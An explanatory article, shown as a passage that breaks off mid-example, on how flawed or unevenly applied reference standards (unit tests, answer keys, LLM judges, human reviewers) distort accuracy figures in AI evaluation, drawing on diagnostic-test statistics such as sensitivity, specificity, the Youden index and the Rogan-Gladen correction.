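# Imperfect and differential reference standards in checking AI outputs

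## What a reference standard is and how it can fail

A reference standard is the procedure whose results people treat as the truth when they measure accuracy. The term comes from medical research on diagnostic tests, where researchers use a biopsy or a scan to decide whether a patient has a disease, then judge a newer or cheaper test by how well its results match. AI evaluation works the same way. Someone who reports that a model solves 70% of a set of programming tasks has used some procedure, usually a set of automated tests, to decide which of the model's programs work. If that procedure makes mistakes, the 70% is wrong too, sometimes by a lot, and it can be too low as well as too high.

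SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks AI systems to fix real bugs in open-source Python software, counted a faulty patch (a set of changes to the code) as correct because its tests missed a case. The bug was in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy refused to create a point with the coordinates (1, 2) and stopped with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". Its check for imaginary coordinates used a function that extracts a number's imaginary part. With evaluation off, that function always returns something that Python treats as true, even when the imaginary part is zero. SymPy's developers rewrote the check to test whether the imaginary part is zero, while an AI agent called CodeStory wrote a patch that skips the check whenever evaluation is off. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*,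 used a test that tries to create a point with an imaginary coordinate. The developers' version rejects the point, but CodeStory's accepts it. SWE-bench's own tests never try such a point, so CodeStory's patch passed.

This happened in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI had paid 93 developers to screen for bad tests. Screening could not change the fact that tests try only a finite list of inputs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler case from the older benchmark HumanEval. The task was to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them, then converted the result to a set, a data type that does not keep order. The program still passed all the benchmark's tests for this task, but it failed when Liu and colleagues added lists containing 6, 8 and 1.

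### Right, wrong, passed and failed

A checker is anything that passes or fails an AI output. It can make two kinds of mistake. A false accept is a wrong output that the checker passes, like CodeStory's patch, and a false reject is a correct output that it fails. Many papers call these false positives and false negatives.

A single bad test can cause both. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. The task uses flipt, a program with an operator that should return true when a value is absent from a list. In an early version, a bug made the operator do the exact opposite, and the benchmark's tests come from that version. The tests therefore require "false" for the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so a correct program fails and one that reproduces the old bug passes.

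*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a trade-off in making tests stricter. A permissive test can let faulty code through, but a restrictive one can reward code for resembling a reference solution that the AI system never saw.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 600 are right, and a checker goes through them all. The numbers here are invented.

| | Checker passes | Checker fails | Total |
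|---|---|---|---|
| Program is right | 570 | 30 (false rejects) | 600 |
| Program is wrong | 80 (false accepts) | 320 | 400 |

Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that a test classifies correctly, and specificity is the same share for actual negatives. For a checker, a positive is a right output. This checker accepts 570 of 600 right programs, a sensitivity of 95%, and rejects 320 of 400 wrong ones, a specificity of 80%. Its false reject rate is the 5% of right programs it rejects, and its false accept rate is the 20% of wrong programs it accepts. The Youden index, J, is one minus both rates, or 0.75 here. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and a checker that carries no information has a J of 0.

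The false accept rate is easy to confuse with the share of *passed* programs that are wrong, because the two differ only in their denominators. The first is 80 out of 400 wrong programs, or 20%. The second is 80 out of 650 passed programs, or about 12%. An audit (a second, more careful check of outputs that a checker has already judged) tends to produce the second figure. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran strengthened tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, and 2,184 failed. If the new tests are right, about a fifth of the passes were wrong. Calculating the false accept rate of the old tests would also require knowing how many wrong patches they had caught.

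Errors can't be counted until someone decides what "right" means. Medical researchers do this by naming the target condition, the disease that a test should detect. The equivalent for AI outputs can be unclear. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of checkers used in training, gives the example of a correct final answer that a model reached through faulty steps. Passing it is correct if only the answer matters, but a false accept if the reasoning matters too.

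### The kinds of checker

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its results with the expected ones. Proof checkers verify formal proofs mechanically. Lean, the best known, passes every proof through a small kernel that only checks proofs, but its manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem's statement means. Answer matching extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with an answer key, using text rules, a numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. Human graders read an output and judge it, with or without a rubric. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to grade outputs.

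### Scoring a generator and scoring a judge

People use these checkers for two different measurements and often confuse them.

In the first, they want to know what share of outputs a generator (the system that produces them) gets right. A leaderboard score is one such figure. The medical counterpart is prevalence, the share of a population that has a disease, estimated with an imperfect test. People who run a prevalence survey are interested in that share rather than the test, but the test's mistakes distort their estimate. In the table above, the true share is 60% and the checker gives 65%.

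Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat the fraction of responses that an LLM judge passes the way an epidemiologist treats the fraction of people who test positive, and they adopt a correction that Rogan and Gladen devised for that problem in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this correction the classic prevalence estimator under measurement error. Lee and colleagues show why some correction is needed with a limiting case in which a judge that passes everything gives every model a score of 100%, however bad the model is. Yet according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), researchers routinely read raw judge scores as estimates of model quality, without a correction or a confidence interval.

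The second measurement is how often the checker's verdict matches the truth, whether the checker is a judge or a detector for some fault. This corresponds to a diagnostic accuracy study in medicine, where researchers report the sensitivity and specificity of the test under study, called the index test, against a reference standard. *STARD 2015*, a reporting guideline for such studies (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), defines the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether the target condition is present. It reserves the more familiar term "gold standard" for a method that never errs.

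Few reference standards are that good, so the figures need careful reading. Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025), in *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, write that a study of a single test evaluates the agreement between the index test and the reference standard. Agreement is the same as accuracy only if the reference standard is right. The gap between agreement and accuracy can be large. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, cite a commercial dental AI platform with a sensitivity of 92.3% against human readings of the same images and 47.9% against independent scans.

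Whether something is a reference standard or an index test depends on the measurement. SWE-bench's tests were the reference standard when they were used to score CodeStory. When Yu and colleagues compared those tests with strengthened ones, the original tests became the index test and the strengthened ones the reference standard. Lee and colleagues' method uses a judge to score the model and a smaller set of human labels to check the judge, so the judge has both roles. They state that they treat the human labels as the truth, but this is an assumption, and human judgments of the same work can differ. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, software maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written patches that their own projects had already merged.

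Developers also use checkers to train models by reinforcement learning. The model produces many outputs, the checker passes or fails each one, and training makes outputs like the passed ones more likely. A false accept rewards a wrong output, so the model may learn to produce more outputs like it.

### Four biases

*Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) sorts the common faults of accuracy studies into five groups. One, spectrum bias, comes from an unrepresentative mix of patients or test results. The other four concern the reference standard and who receives it, and each has a close equivalent in AI evaluation.

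Imperfect reference standard bias arises when the reference standard, the procedure used to determine the correct answers, misclassifies some cases. If its errors are independent of those of the index test (the test being evaluated), the index test looks worse than it is. Correlated errors, where both err on the same cases more often than expected by chance, usually make the index test look better than it is.

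Another task from SWE-bench Verified shows both directions. It required Django, a web framework, to pass a database password to another program in a way that works only if the password is text. Yu and colleagues found 25 AI patches that omit the conversion to text. All 25 pass the original tests, which use only a password that is already text. If a researcher measured LLM judges against those tests, a judge that rejected the patches for the missing conversion would be marked wrong 25 times, while one that overlooked the problem would be marked right on all 25.

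The next two biases usually arise because the reference standard is expensive or difficult to apply. Catalog of Bias' *Verification bias* explains that many reference tests are invasive, expensive or risky, so patients and clinicians are less likely to pursue them after a negative first result. The expense of careful human review is enough to produce the same pattern in checking AI outputs.

Partial verification occurs when cases with a positive index test are more likely to receive the reference standard, and the study excludes the cases that do not receive it. The study then overestimates sensitivity and underestimates specificity. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and engineers reviewed only those. Scoring the filter on those 286 tasks alone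 would give a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, whatever the filter's quality, because the sample contains no unflagged tasks.

In differential verification, every case is checked against a reference standard, but which standard is used depends on the index test's result. This distorts accuracy only if the two standards can produce different results for the same case, and it can make accuracy look either higher or lower than it is. METR's study used SWE-bench's automated grading as the index test and examined how many AI patches maintainers would accept. Maintainers reviewed the patches that had passed, while in the main analysis the patches that had failed kept their "fail" without review. Review could therefore overturn a pass but not a failure, so any good patch that the tests had wrongly failed was still counted as bad. To check the assumption that failed patches were unacceptable,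 METR had maintainers review 31 of them, which is more than many evaluations do.

Incorporation bias occurs when the index test's result helps determine the reference verdict, so the test is partly graded against itself. This inflates both sensitivity and specificity. Kohn and colleagues also count it as incorporation bias when expert reviewers know the index test's result. METR's maintainers were in a mild version of this position. They could not run the projects' usual automated tests, so METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader.

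A much stronger version of this problem appears in some training methods that *Checking the Checkers* describes, which use the model's own majority vote instead of an answer key. Suppose a model answers a question sixteen times and gives the same wrong answer nine times. That wrong answer becomes the key, so the nine copies pass and any right answer among the other seven fails.

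## Theory: the arithmetic of a check with known error rates

A model's measured pass rate depends on its true rate and on the checker's two error rates, and anyone can work out the relationship by hand. Right outputs pass unless the checker falsely rejects them. Wrong outputs fail unless it falsely accepts them. On average, then:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − false reject rate) + (1 − true rate) × false accept rate

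Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are right, and a checker has a false accept rate of 10% and a false reject rate of 20%. The checker passes 480 of the 600 right outputs and 40 of the 400 wrong ones, 520 in total, so a model that is right 60% of the time scores 52%. Of the outputs that pass, 92% are right (480 out of 520).

Now suppose the same checker grades a much weaker model, with only 100 right outputs in 1,000.

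| | 600 right | 100 right |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs that pass | 480 | 80 |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 40 | 90 |
| All passes | 520 | 170 |
| True rate | 60% | 10% |
| Measured rate | 52% | 17% |
| Share of passes that are right | 92% | 47% |

The checker has not changed, but its score is now too high instead of too low, and a pass is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The checker still passes 10% of wrong outputs, but there are now 900 of them instead of 400, so it makes 90 wrong passes against 80 good ones, compared with 40 against 480 before. The 92% therefore depends on both the checker and the model, and can't be carried over to a harder set of tasks or to a setting where someone keeps drawing outputs until one passes.

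### J as a slope

The same formula can be rearranged into a straight line, the form that appears in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*:

measured rate = false accept rate + J × true rate

For this checker, the Youden index J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. J is the slope of the line, so a model whose true accuracy rises by 10 points gains only 7 on the benchmark. The line starts at 10%, the score of a model that gets everything wrong, and ends at 80%, the score of a perfect one. If scores on such a benchmark level off near 80%, the cause may be the checker's errors rather than a limit on the models' ability.

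The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate equals the false accept rate divided by the sum of the two error rates, as Lee and colleagues derive. For the checker above, this crossing point is 0.1 / 0.3, or one third. Models with a lower true rate get scores that are too high, and models with a higher one get scores that are too low. A model exactly at the crossing point gets the correct score, although in 1,000 outputs the checker would still fail about 67 right ones and pass about 67 wrong ones. In Lee and colleagues' example, an LLM judge with 30% false accepts and 10% false rejects, the crossing point is 75%.

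### Working backwards

Someone who knows the two error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false accept rate) / J

For the first model this gives (0.52 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.60, and for the weaker model (0.17 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.10. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they called the frequency of positive tests a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

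*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, shows how bad it can be with an example from a survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. A separate validation study found that the test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. The correction implies that more than half of the 12 positives were false, because almost everyone in the survey was uninfected and the test wrongly gives a positive result for about 3% of uninfected people.

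The formula breaks down when J is zero, because every model then gets the same score and their true scores can't be recovered. Edwards and colleagues point out that the correction still works when J is negative, meaning the test is wrong more often than chance, because reliably wrong verdicts also carry information.

The correction can also return impossible answers. If a model scored 5% with the checker above, its corrected rate would be −7%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs taken from different reviewers are similar. The paper reports a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 pairs with known answers. At that specificity, GPT-5.4 would call about 3.2% of pairs similar even if none were. When the measured share fell below that, the researchers set the corrected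 share to zero. A result outside the range from 0 to 1 can mean that the assumed error rates are wrong for the data, but in a small sample it can also happen by chance.

Dividing by J also magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 outputs, a measured rate of 52% has a standard error of about 1.6 points before the correction and 2.3 points after it. If J were 0.1, the corrected standard error would be 16 points, and the correction would be almost useless even if the error rates were known perfectly. In practice people have to estimate those rates from a labelled sample, which adds more uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues' corrected HIV prevalence of 2.4% has a standard error of 3.7 points, mostly because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people.

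### How two models can swap places

If a checker has the same error rates on two models, the measured gap between them is J times the true gap. The gap shrinks, but as long as J is positive and sampling noise is ignored, the better model stays ahead. Many people rely on this when they defend a flawed benchmark as good enough for rankings.

The check can rank two models in the wrong order when its error rates differ between them. Suppose a second model is right 55% of the time, 5 points less than the first. The checker falsely rejects 20% of its right outputs, as before, but falsely accepts 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 440 right ones and 135 wrong ones pass, so the second model scores 57.5%, while the first scores 52%. Any false accept rate above about 18% would have put the worse model ahead.

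There is generally no reason to expect a check to have the same error rates on different models. A false accept rate is an average over the wrong outputs a model produces. If one model's bad programs crash and another's fail only on unusual inputs, the same tests will catch many more of the first model's mistakes. The error rates of medical tests also depend on the cases tested, as Kohn and colleagues illustrate with a blood test for acute heart failure. Its specificity was 76% among 842 emergency patients who were short of breath for other reasons. Leaving out the 72 of them who had a chronic heart problem would have raised the specificity to about 82%.

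Correcting both models with one pair of error rates makes the reversal worse. If an evaluator measured the checker's error rates on the first model's outputs and applied them to both models, the first would come out at 60% and the second at 68%. The second model's false lead would grow from 5.5 points to almost 8, because a shared correction divides the measured gap by J. Correcting the second model with its own error rates, which give a J of 0.5, returns the true 55%.

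*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports real data in which two LLM judges reversed the ranking of two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was truly ahead by 4.8 points, but the judges put it behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points. A shared correction increased these false deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The 95% confidence intervals for all four estimates excluded zero.

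The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with J values of 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma and 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen. Their raw scores were too high for Qwen and too low for Gemma, so false rejects must have outnumbered false accepts on Gemma's answers. Using each model's own error rates in the Rogan-Gladen formula removed the confident wrong answer but left very uncertain estimates. For one judge, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

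Biology was an extreme case, and checking J would have revealed the problem. Mathematics is in a way more worrying, because the two models were almost tied (a true gap of 0.3 points) and J was moderate for both, with no clear difference between them. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals again excluded zero. Ranking closely matched models requires a checker whose error rates are very nearly equal across models, and a small labelled sample can't establish that.

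### Scoring a judge against a flawed key

So far the checker has been scoring a model. The arithmetic changes when someone scores a judge instead by comparing its verdicts with a key, which is a set of verdicts from a reference standard on the same outputs. The key's mistakes then count against the judge.

In the earlier example, 600 of the 1,000 outputs are right. If the key has the wrong verdict on 10% of the right outputs and 10% of the wrong ones, it labels 580 outputs "right", 540 of them correctly, and 420 "wrong", 360 of them correctly. A perfect judge agrees with 900 of the 1,000 labels, so its measured accuracy is 90%, even though all 100 of its apparent mistakes are mistakes in the key. Its apparent sensitivity is 540 out of 580, or 93%, and its apparent specificity is 360 out of 420, or 86%.

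For a judge that makes mistakes of its own, the simplest assumption is that its errors are independent of the key's, given the truth. That is, among the right outputs, the judge is no more likely to err where the key errs than anywhere else, and likewise among the wrong ones. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derive the size of the bias under this assumption. In words, their result is:

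apparent sensitivity = true sensitivity − (judge's J × share of "right" labels that are mistaken)

apparent specificity = true specificity − (judge's J × share of "wrong" labels that are mistaken)

The first line needs a correction because some outputs labelled "right" are really wrong. The judge passes those at its false accept rate instead of its sensitivity, and the difference between these two rates is J. Both corrections are subtractions, so under independence a useful judge looks either worse than it is or the same.

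The damage from reference errors depends heavily on what proportion of outputs are right. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* gives an example with 1,000 cases, 100 of them truly positive, and a reference that errs on 10% of each class. The reference labels 180 cases positive, and half of those labels are wrong. A classifier with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% then has an apparent sensitivity of 50%, as do a perfect classifier and a coin flip. Apparent sensitivity alone therefore can't distinguish them, but apparent specificity is 79% for the 80% classifier and 99% for the perfect one.

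Independence still preserves the ranking of judges by J. Adding the two lines above shows that a judge's apparent J is its true J multiplied by a number that depends only on the key and the mix of outputs, so every judge's J shrinks in the same proportion. That number is 0.79 with 600 right outputs and 0.49 with 100.

### Correlated errors

A judge that makes exactly the same mistakes as the key is wrong on 100 of the 1,000 outputs but agrees with the key on all 1,000. Its measured accuracy is 100%, against 90% for the perfect judge, so an evaluator who used this key to choose between them would pick the worse one. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, warn of the same problem in medicine, where an imperfect reference can bias the comparison between two tests as well as the accuracy estimate for each.

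Real judges fall somewhere between independence and copying, and a covariance measures where. Take a judge that passes 80% of right outputs and a key that passes 90% of them. If their errors were independent, both would pass 72% of the right outputs. If both in fact pass 77%, the covariance among right outputs is 0.05. The wrong outputs have a covariance of their own, calculated in the same way. Subtil and colleagues average the two, weighting them by the shares of right and wrong outputs, and the result can be read as extra agreement:

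extra agreement = true rate × covariance among right outputs + (1 − true rate) × covariance among wrong outputs

The apparent sensitivity is the figure for independent errors plus this amount divided by the share of all outputs labelled "right". For specificity, the divisor is the share labelled "wrong".

Shared mistakes raise the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity, while the key's errors lower them. Measured sensitivity is too high when the extra agreement from shared mistakes exceeds the judge's J times the share of all outputs that the key falsely accepts. Measured specificity is too high when that extra agreement exceeds J times the share of all outputs that the key falsely rejects.

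These thresholds resolve an apparent disagreement in the medical literature. According to *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022), Valenstein concluded in 1990 that highly correlated errors make measured sensitivity and specificity too high. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues object in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* (2012) that positive dependence doesn't guarantee this. In their example, the test and the reference each have 80% sensitivity and specificity, with moderate positive dependence between their errors. Measured sensitivity is too low when the disease is rare and too high when it is common, and the reverse is true of specificity.

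A covariance of 0.06 in both groups reproduces the pattern. If 20% of cases are positive, apparent sensitivity is 69% and apparent specificity is 85%. If 80% are positive, the two figures swap. At the largest covariance possible here, 0.16, both figures are too high at any prevalence. So Valenstein is right about strong correlation, and Walter and colleagues are right that moderate correlation can leave one figure too low.

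A key that never falsely accepts anything has a sensitivity threshold of zero, so any positive extra agreement inflates a judge's measured sensitivity. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* constructs a case in which the reference test misses half of the infected patients but never gives a false positive. If a new test has a true sensitivity of 80%, its measured sensitivity is also 80% when the two tests' errors are independent, but 96% when their results have a correlation of 0.4 among the infected. A strict test suite that fails many good programs but passes no bad ones would inflate a judge's measured sensitivity in the same way if the judge also tended to reject the good programs that the suite fails.

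Kohn and colleagues think independent errors are less common than positively correlated ones, because cases differ in difficulty. Both tests are more likely to miss patients with mild or early disease, and to give false positives for patients who don't have the disease but have a similar-looking condition. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* treats independence as a reasonable assumption when the test and the reference work by different mechanisms. Subtil and colleagues add that errors can be negatively correlated, for instance when two tests pick up different subgroups of patients. Negative correlation makes the judge look even worse than independence does.

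The same reasoning applies to AI outputs. If a judge evaluated CodeStory's faulty SymPy patch by rerunning the example in the bug report, it would pass the patch for the same reason SWE-bench's tests did.

A judge's score can be corrected for a flawed key with a formula similar to Rogan and Gladen's, but the usual one assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the key's. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) used simulations to test a version by Staquet and colleagues. It recovered the true figures when errors were independent and the reference's error rates were known, except that it sometimes gave impossible values when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of cases were positive. It performed poorly when errors were correlated. In one of their clinical datasets, the correction raised the sensitivity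 of a cell test for precancerous lesions from 65% to 89%.

For the judge that copies the key, the formula gives an impossible sensitivity of 109%, so the failure is obvious. A weaker correlation is harder to spot. In one example, the judge's true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, the key has 10% errors, 600 of 1,000 outputs are right, and the covariance between judge and key is 0.05 for both right and wrong outputs. The judge's raw sensitivity is 84%, which is already too high, and the correction raises it to 90%.

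## Theory: when the check depends on the output

The calculations so far assume that every output gets the same check. Evaluators often vary the check for sensible reasons. They may recheck only results that surprise them, or have experts check only outputs that have already passed a quick test. This is called differential verification, and *Evaluating diagnostic accuracy in the face of multiple reference standards* (2013) warns that it can severely bias accuracy figures, though some forms are riskier than others.

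The bias arises only when both of Kohn and colleagues' conditions hold: the choice of check depends on the result under study, and the checks can disagree. If a coin toss decided which outputs got the better check, the weaker check's mistakes would still distort the final figure, but the result under study would not influence which outputs those mistakes affected.

### Auditing only one side

The earlier checker judges 1,000 outputs, 600 of them right, with a false reject rate of 20% and a false accept rate of 10%. It passes 520 outputs, of which 40 are wrong, and fails 480, of which 120 are right. We now add an auditor who never makes a mistake.

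| The auditor reviews | Effect | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 52% |
| The 480 failures | Restores 120 right outputs | 64% |
| The 520 passes | Removes 40 wrong outputs | 48% |
| All 1,000 outputs | Both | 60% |

Reviewing only the failures turns a score that was 8 points too low into one that is 4 points too high, even though every change the auditor makes is correct. The original 52% contained two errors of opposite sign. False rejects took 12 points off the true 60%, and false accepts added 4. Auditing the failures removes the 12-point error but leaves the 4-point one, so the score rises to 64%. Auditing only the passes removes the 4-point error but leaves the 12-point one, so the score falls to 48%, which is further from the truth than the unaudited score.

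In general, with a perfect auditor:

score after auditing failures = true rate + (1 − true rate) × false accept rate

score after auditing passes = true rate × (1 − false reject rate)

Auditing only the failures gives a rate that can't be lower than the true rate, and auditing only the passes gives one that can't be higher. A one-sided audit is therefore still useful as a bound. For example, if an auditor checks only the failures and arrives at 64%, the model is right at most 64% of the time.

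Extending a one-sided audit doesn't reliably make the score more accurate either. If the auditor reviewed a random 320 of the 480 failures, about 80 would be re-marked as right and the score would be 60%, which happens to be the true value. Reviewing the other 160 would push the score too high. If the auditor instead reviews the same random share of passes and failures, the score moves steadily from 52% towards 60% as that share grows and, apart from sampling noise, never overshoots.

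### What happens to comparisons

Suppose two models are both right 60% of the time, and the same checker grades both with the same error rates. One developer appeals the answers marked wrong, and the other doesn't. The first developer's model scores 64% and the second's scores 52%, a gap of 12 points between equally accurate models, even if every successful appeal was justified.

Giving both models the same one-sided audit removes that unfairness, but it may still rank them in the wrong order. In the previous section, the second model was right 55% of the time but scored 57.5%, ahead of the better model's 52%, because the checker falsely accepted 30% of its wrong outputs. Auditing both models' failures raises the scores to 68.5% for the worse model and 64% for the better one, so the worse model still leads. Auditing both models' passes lowers the scores to 44% and 48%, which puts the better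 model ahead. Auditing passes works here because the two models differ in their false accept rates. If they had differed in their false reject rates instead, auditing failures would have been the better choice, but an evaluator usually doesn't know which case applies.

The check can also vary by type of task. For example, a benchmark might have 500 mathematics problems graded against a perfect answer key and 500 programming tasks graded by tests that pass every correct program and 40% of the incorrect ones.

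| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, right | 400 | 220 |
| Programs, right | 200 | 400 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 120 | 40 |
| True rate | 60% | 62% |
| Measured rate | 72% | 66% |

Model B is better, but Model A scores 6 points higher, even though the check has the same error rates for both models on each type of task. Over the whole benchmark, the false accept rate is 30% for Model A and about 11% for Model B, because most of Model A's wrong answers are programs. One more right answer in mathematics adds a full point to the count, while one more right program adds only 0.6 on average, since a wrong program would have had a 40% chance of passing anyway. Uneven checking therefore changes how much each type of task counts towards the score, even if nobody intended it to.

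Separate scores would expose the problem. Model A scores 80% in mathematics against Model B's 44%, and 64% in programming against Model B's 88%. Both rankings are correct. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) recommends reporting results separately, and traces the bias to researchers treating two reference tests as interchangeable and pooling the results. It adds that two references may define the target differently. For example, unit tests check whether a patch behaves correctly, while software maintainers judge whether they would merge it. A score that mixes these verdicts doesn't estimate either the share of patches that behave correctly or the share that maintainers would merge.

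### Scoring a judge when the reference varies

Differential verification has a different effect when we study a judge rather than a model. Suppose a judge, like the checker above, passes 480 of 600 right outputs and 40 of 400 wrong ones, so its true sensitivity is 80% and its true specificity is 90%. The reference can misclassify an output in four ways. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) gives the algebra for all four, and the effects follow from it.

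| Judge's verdict | Truth | Reference's verdict | Measured sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Right | Wrong | Both fall |
| Pass | Wrong | Right | Both rise |
| Fail | Right | Wrong | Both rise |
| Fail | Wrong | Right | Both fall |

A reference standard can wrongly pass or wrongly fail an output, and either mistake can agree with the judge or contradict it. A mistake that agrees with the judge raises the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity, and one that contradicts the judge lowers both. All four kinds of mistake can occur when every output gets the same reference standard. Differential verification, in which the reference standard depends on the output, removes only some of them.

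In *Bias in estimating accuracy of a binary screening test*, Alonzo, Brinton and colleagues (2011) analyse a design in which a share of the positives and a share of the negatives get a gold standard test, and the rest get an imperfect one. In the simplest case, a perfect auditor checks every output that the judge passed, and a weaker check is used for every output that the judge failed. Only the last two rows of the table are then possible, and the bias depends on which is more common.

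If the weaker check is too strict and marks as wrong 60 of the 120 right outputs that the judge failed, measured sensitivity is 480 out of 540, or 89%, and measured specificity is 420 out of 460, or 91%, both too high. If the check is too lenient and passes 60 of the 360 wrong outputs that the judge failed, measured sensitivity is 73% and specificity is 88%, both too low. If it makes both sets of mistakes, they cancel and the measured figures match the judge's true 80% and 90%, even though the reference is wrong about 120 of the 480 outputs the judge failed. Kohn and colleagues describe the same two biases in medicine, where the weaker check is often a period of follow-up. Follow-up inflates both figures when a disease can clear up unnoticed, and deflates both when a disease becomes detectable only later.

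Using a better check on part of the sample can even make a correct figure wrong. Suppose the strict check, which misses half of all right outputs and never passes a wrong one, had graded everything, with errors independent of the judge's. Measured sensitivity would have been 240 out of 300, the correct 80%, and measured specificity only 60%. Having the perfect auditor grade the judge's passes brings specificity close to its true value, at 91%, but moves sensitivity from 80% to 89%. If the auditor also graded a random half of the outputs the judge failed, sensitivity would come down to 84%. Kohn and colleagues say the size of the bias depends on how often the judge's result determines the choice of check and how often the checks disagree, and this example shows both.

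### Rechecking only the disagreements

A popular shortcut is to compare the judge with an existing key and have an expert review only the disagreements, since at least one of the two must be wrong in each. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis. It favors the judge, because the expert corrects the key's mistakes that lower the judge's figures but leaves in all the mistakes that agree with the judge.

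Hawkins and colleagues show that the revised figures are always higher than the original ones, but not always closer to the truth. Either set can be closer, even for the same judge. Suppose a judge's true sensitivity is 80% and its true specificity is 90%. If the key mislabels 10% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones, independently of the judge, the raw estimates are 75% and 80%. Rechecking disagreements raises them to 82% and 91%, which are much closer to the true values.

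Suppose that the key's errors are correlated with the judge's. The key rejects 50 right outputs, 30 of which the judge also fails, and accepts 50 wrong ones, 20 of which the judge also passes. The raw figures happen to be exactly right, and rechecking the disagreements inflates them to 85% and 95%. In the worst case, the judge and the key share every mistake, so there are no disagreements to recheck and the judge appears perfect.

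The expert therefore has to see some cases where the judge and the key agree. A random sample is enough if the evaluator scales the results up to the size of the group sampled. In an example with 3,000 invented cases, Hawkins and colleagues take 200 from each of the four combinations of test and reference results, and the estimated sensitivity rises from 90% to 95.6%.

### When one judge decides what gets reviewed

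Comparing two judges is harder still if their own alarms determine which outputs get the careful check. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* (Glueck, Lamb and colleagues, 2009) models screening trials in which each person takes two tests. A suspicious enough score on either test leads to an invasive, accurate examination, while everyone else gets follow-up that misses some cases. The bias typically inflates sensitivity strongly and lowers specificity slightly, but its size can differ between the tests, which can make the worse test appear better.

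In an invented example, Detector A flags 60 of 100 faulty outputs and Detector B flags 70, independently of each other. Reviewers read everything that A flags, but they follow up only B's most confident alarms, which cover 20 of the faults. They find the 60 faults that A flagged and about 8 of the other 40. Nobody notices the remaining 32, so the study counts them as good outputs. Of the 68 known faults, A flagged 60 (88%) and B flagged 50 (74%). B looks worse even though it flagged more of the 100 faults, and the study counts 20 of the faults it flagged as false alarms. A new detector is at this disadvantage whenever evaluators compare it with one whose alarms already determine what people review.

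Checks run in sequence need similar care. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* examines trials in which only people with a negative first test take a second, and finds that the second test's accuracy differs from what a trial of that test alone would give. Suppose unit tests have caught 360 of 400 wrong programs. A judge may do poorly on the remaining 40 because their errors are subtle, so its record on them is weak evidence of how it would do on all 400.

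### When the answer key comes from an output

Incorporation bias occurs when the output being graded has helped to produce the reference answer. Suppose two models are each right on 60% of 1,000 questions, independently of each other, and someone makes the answer key by editing Model A's answers. The editor leaves every right answer unchanged but misses half of the wrong ones, so 200 of Model A's 400 errors end up in the answer key.

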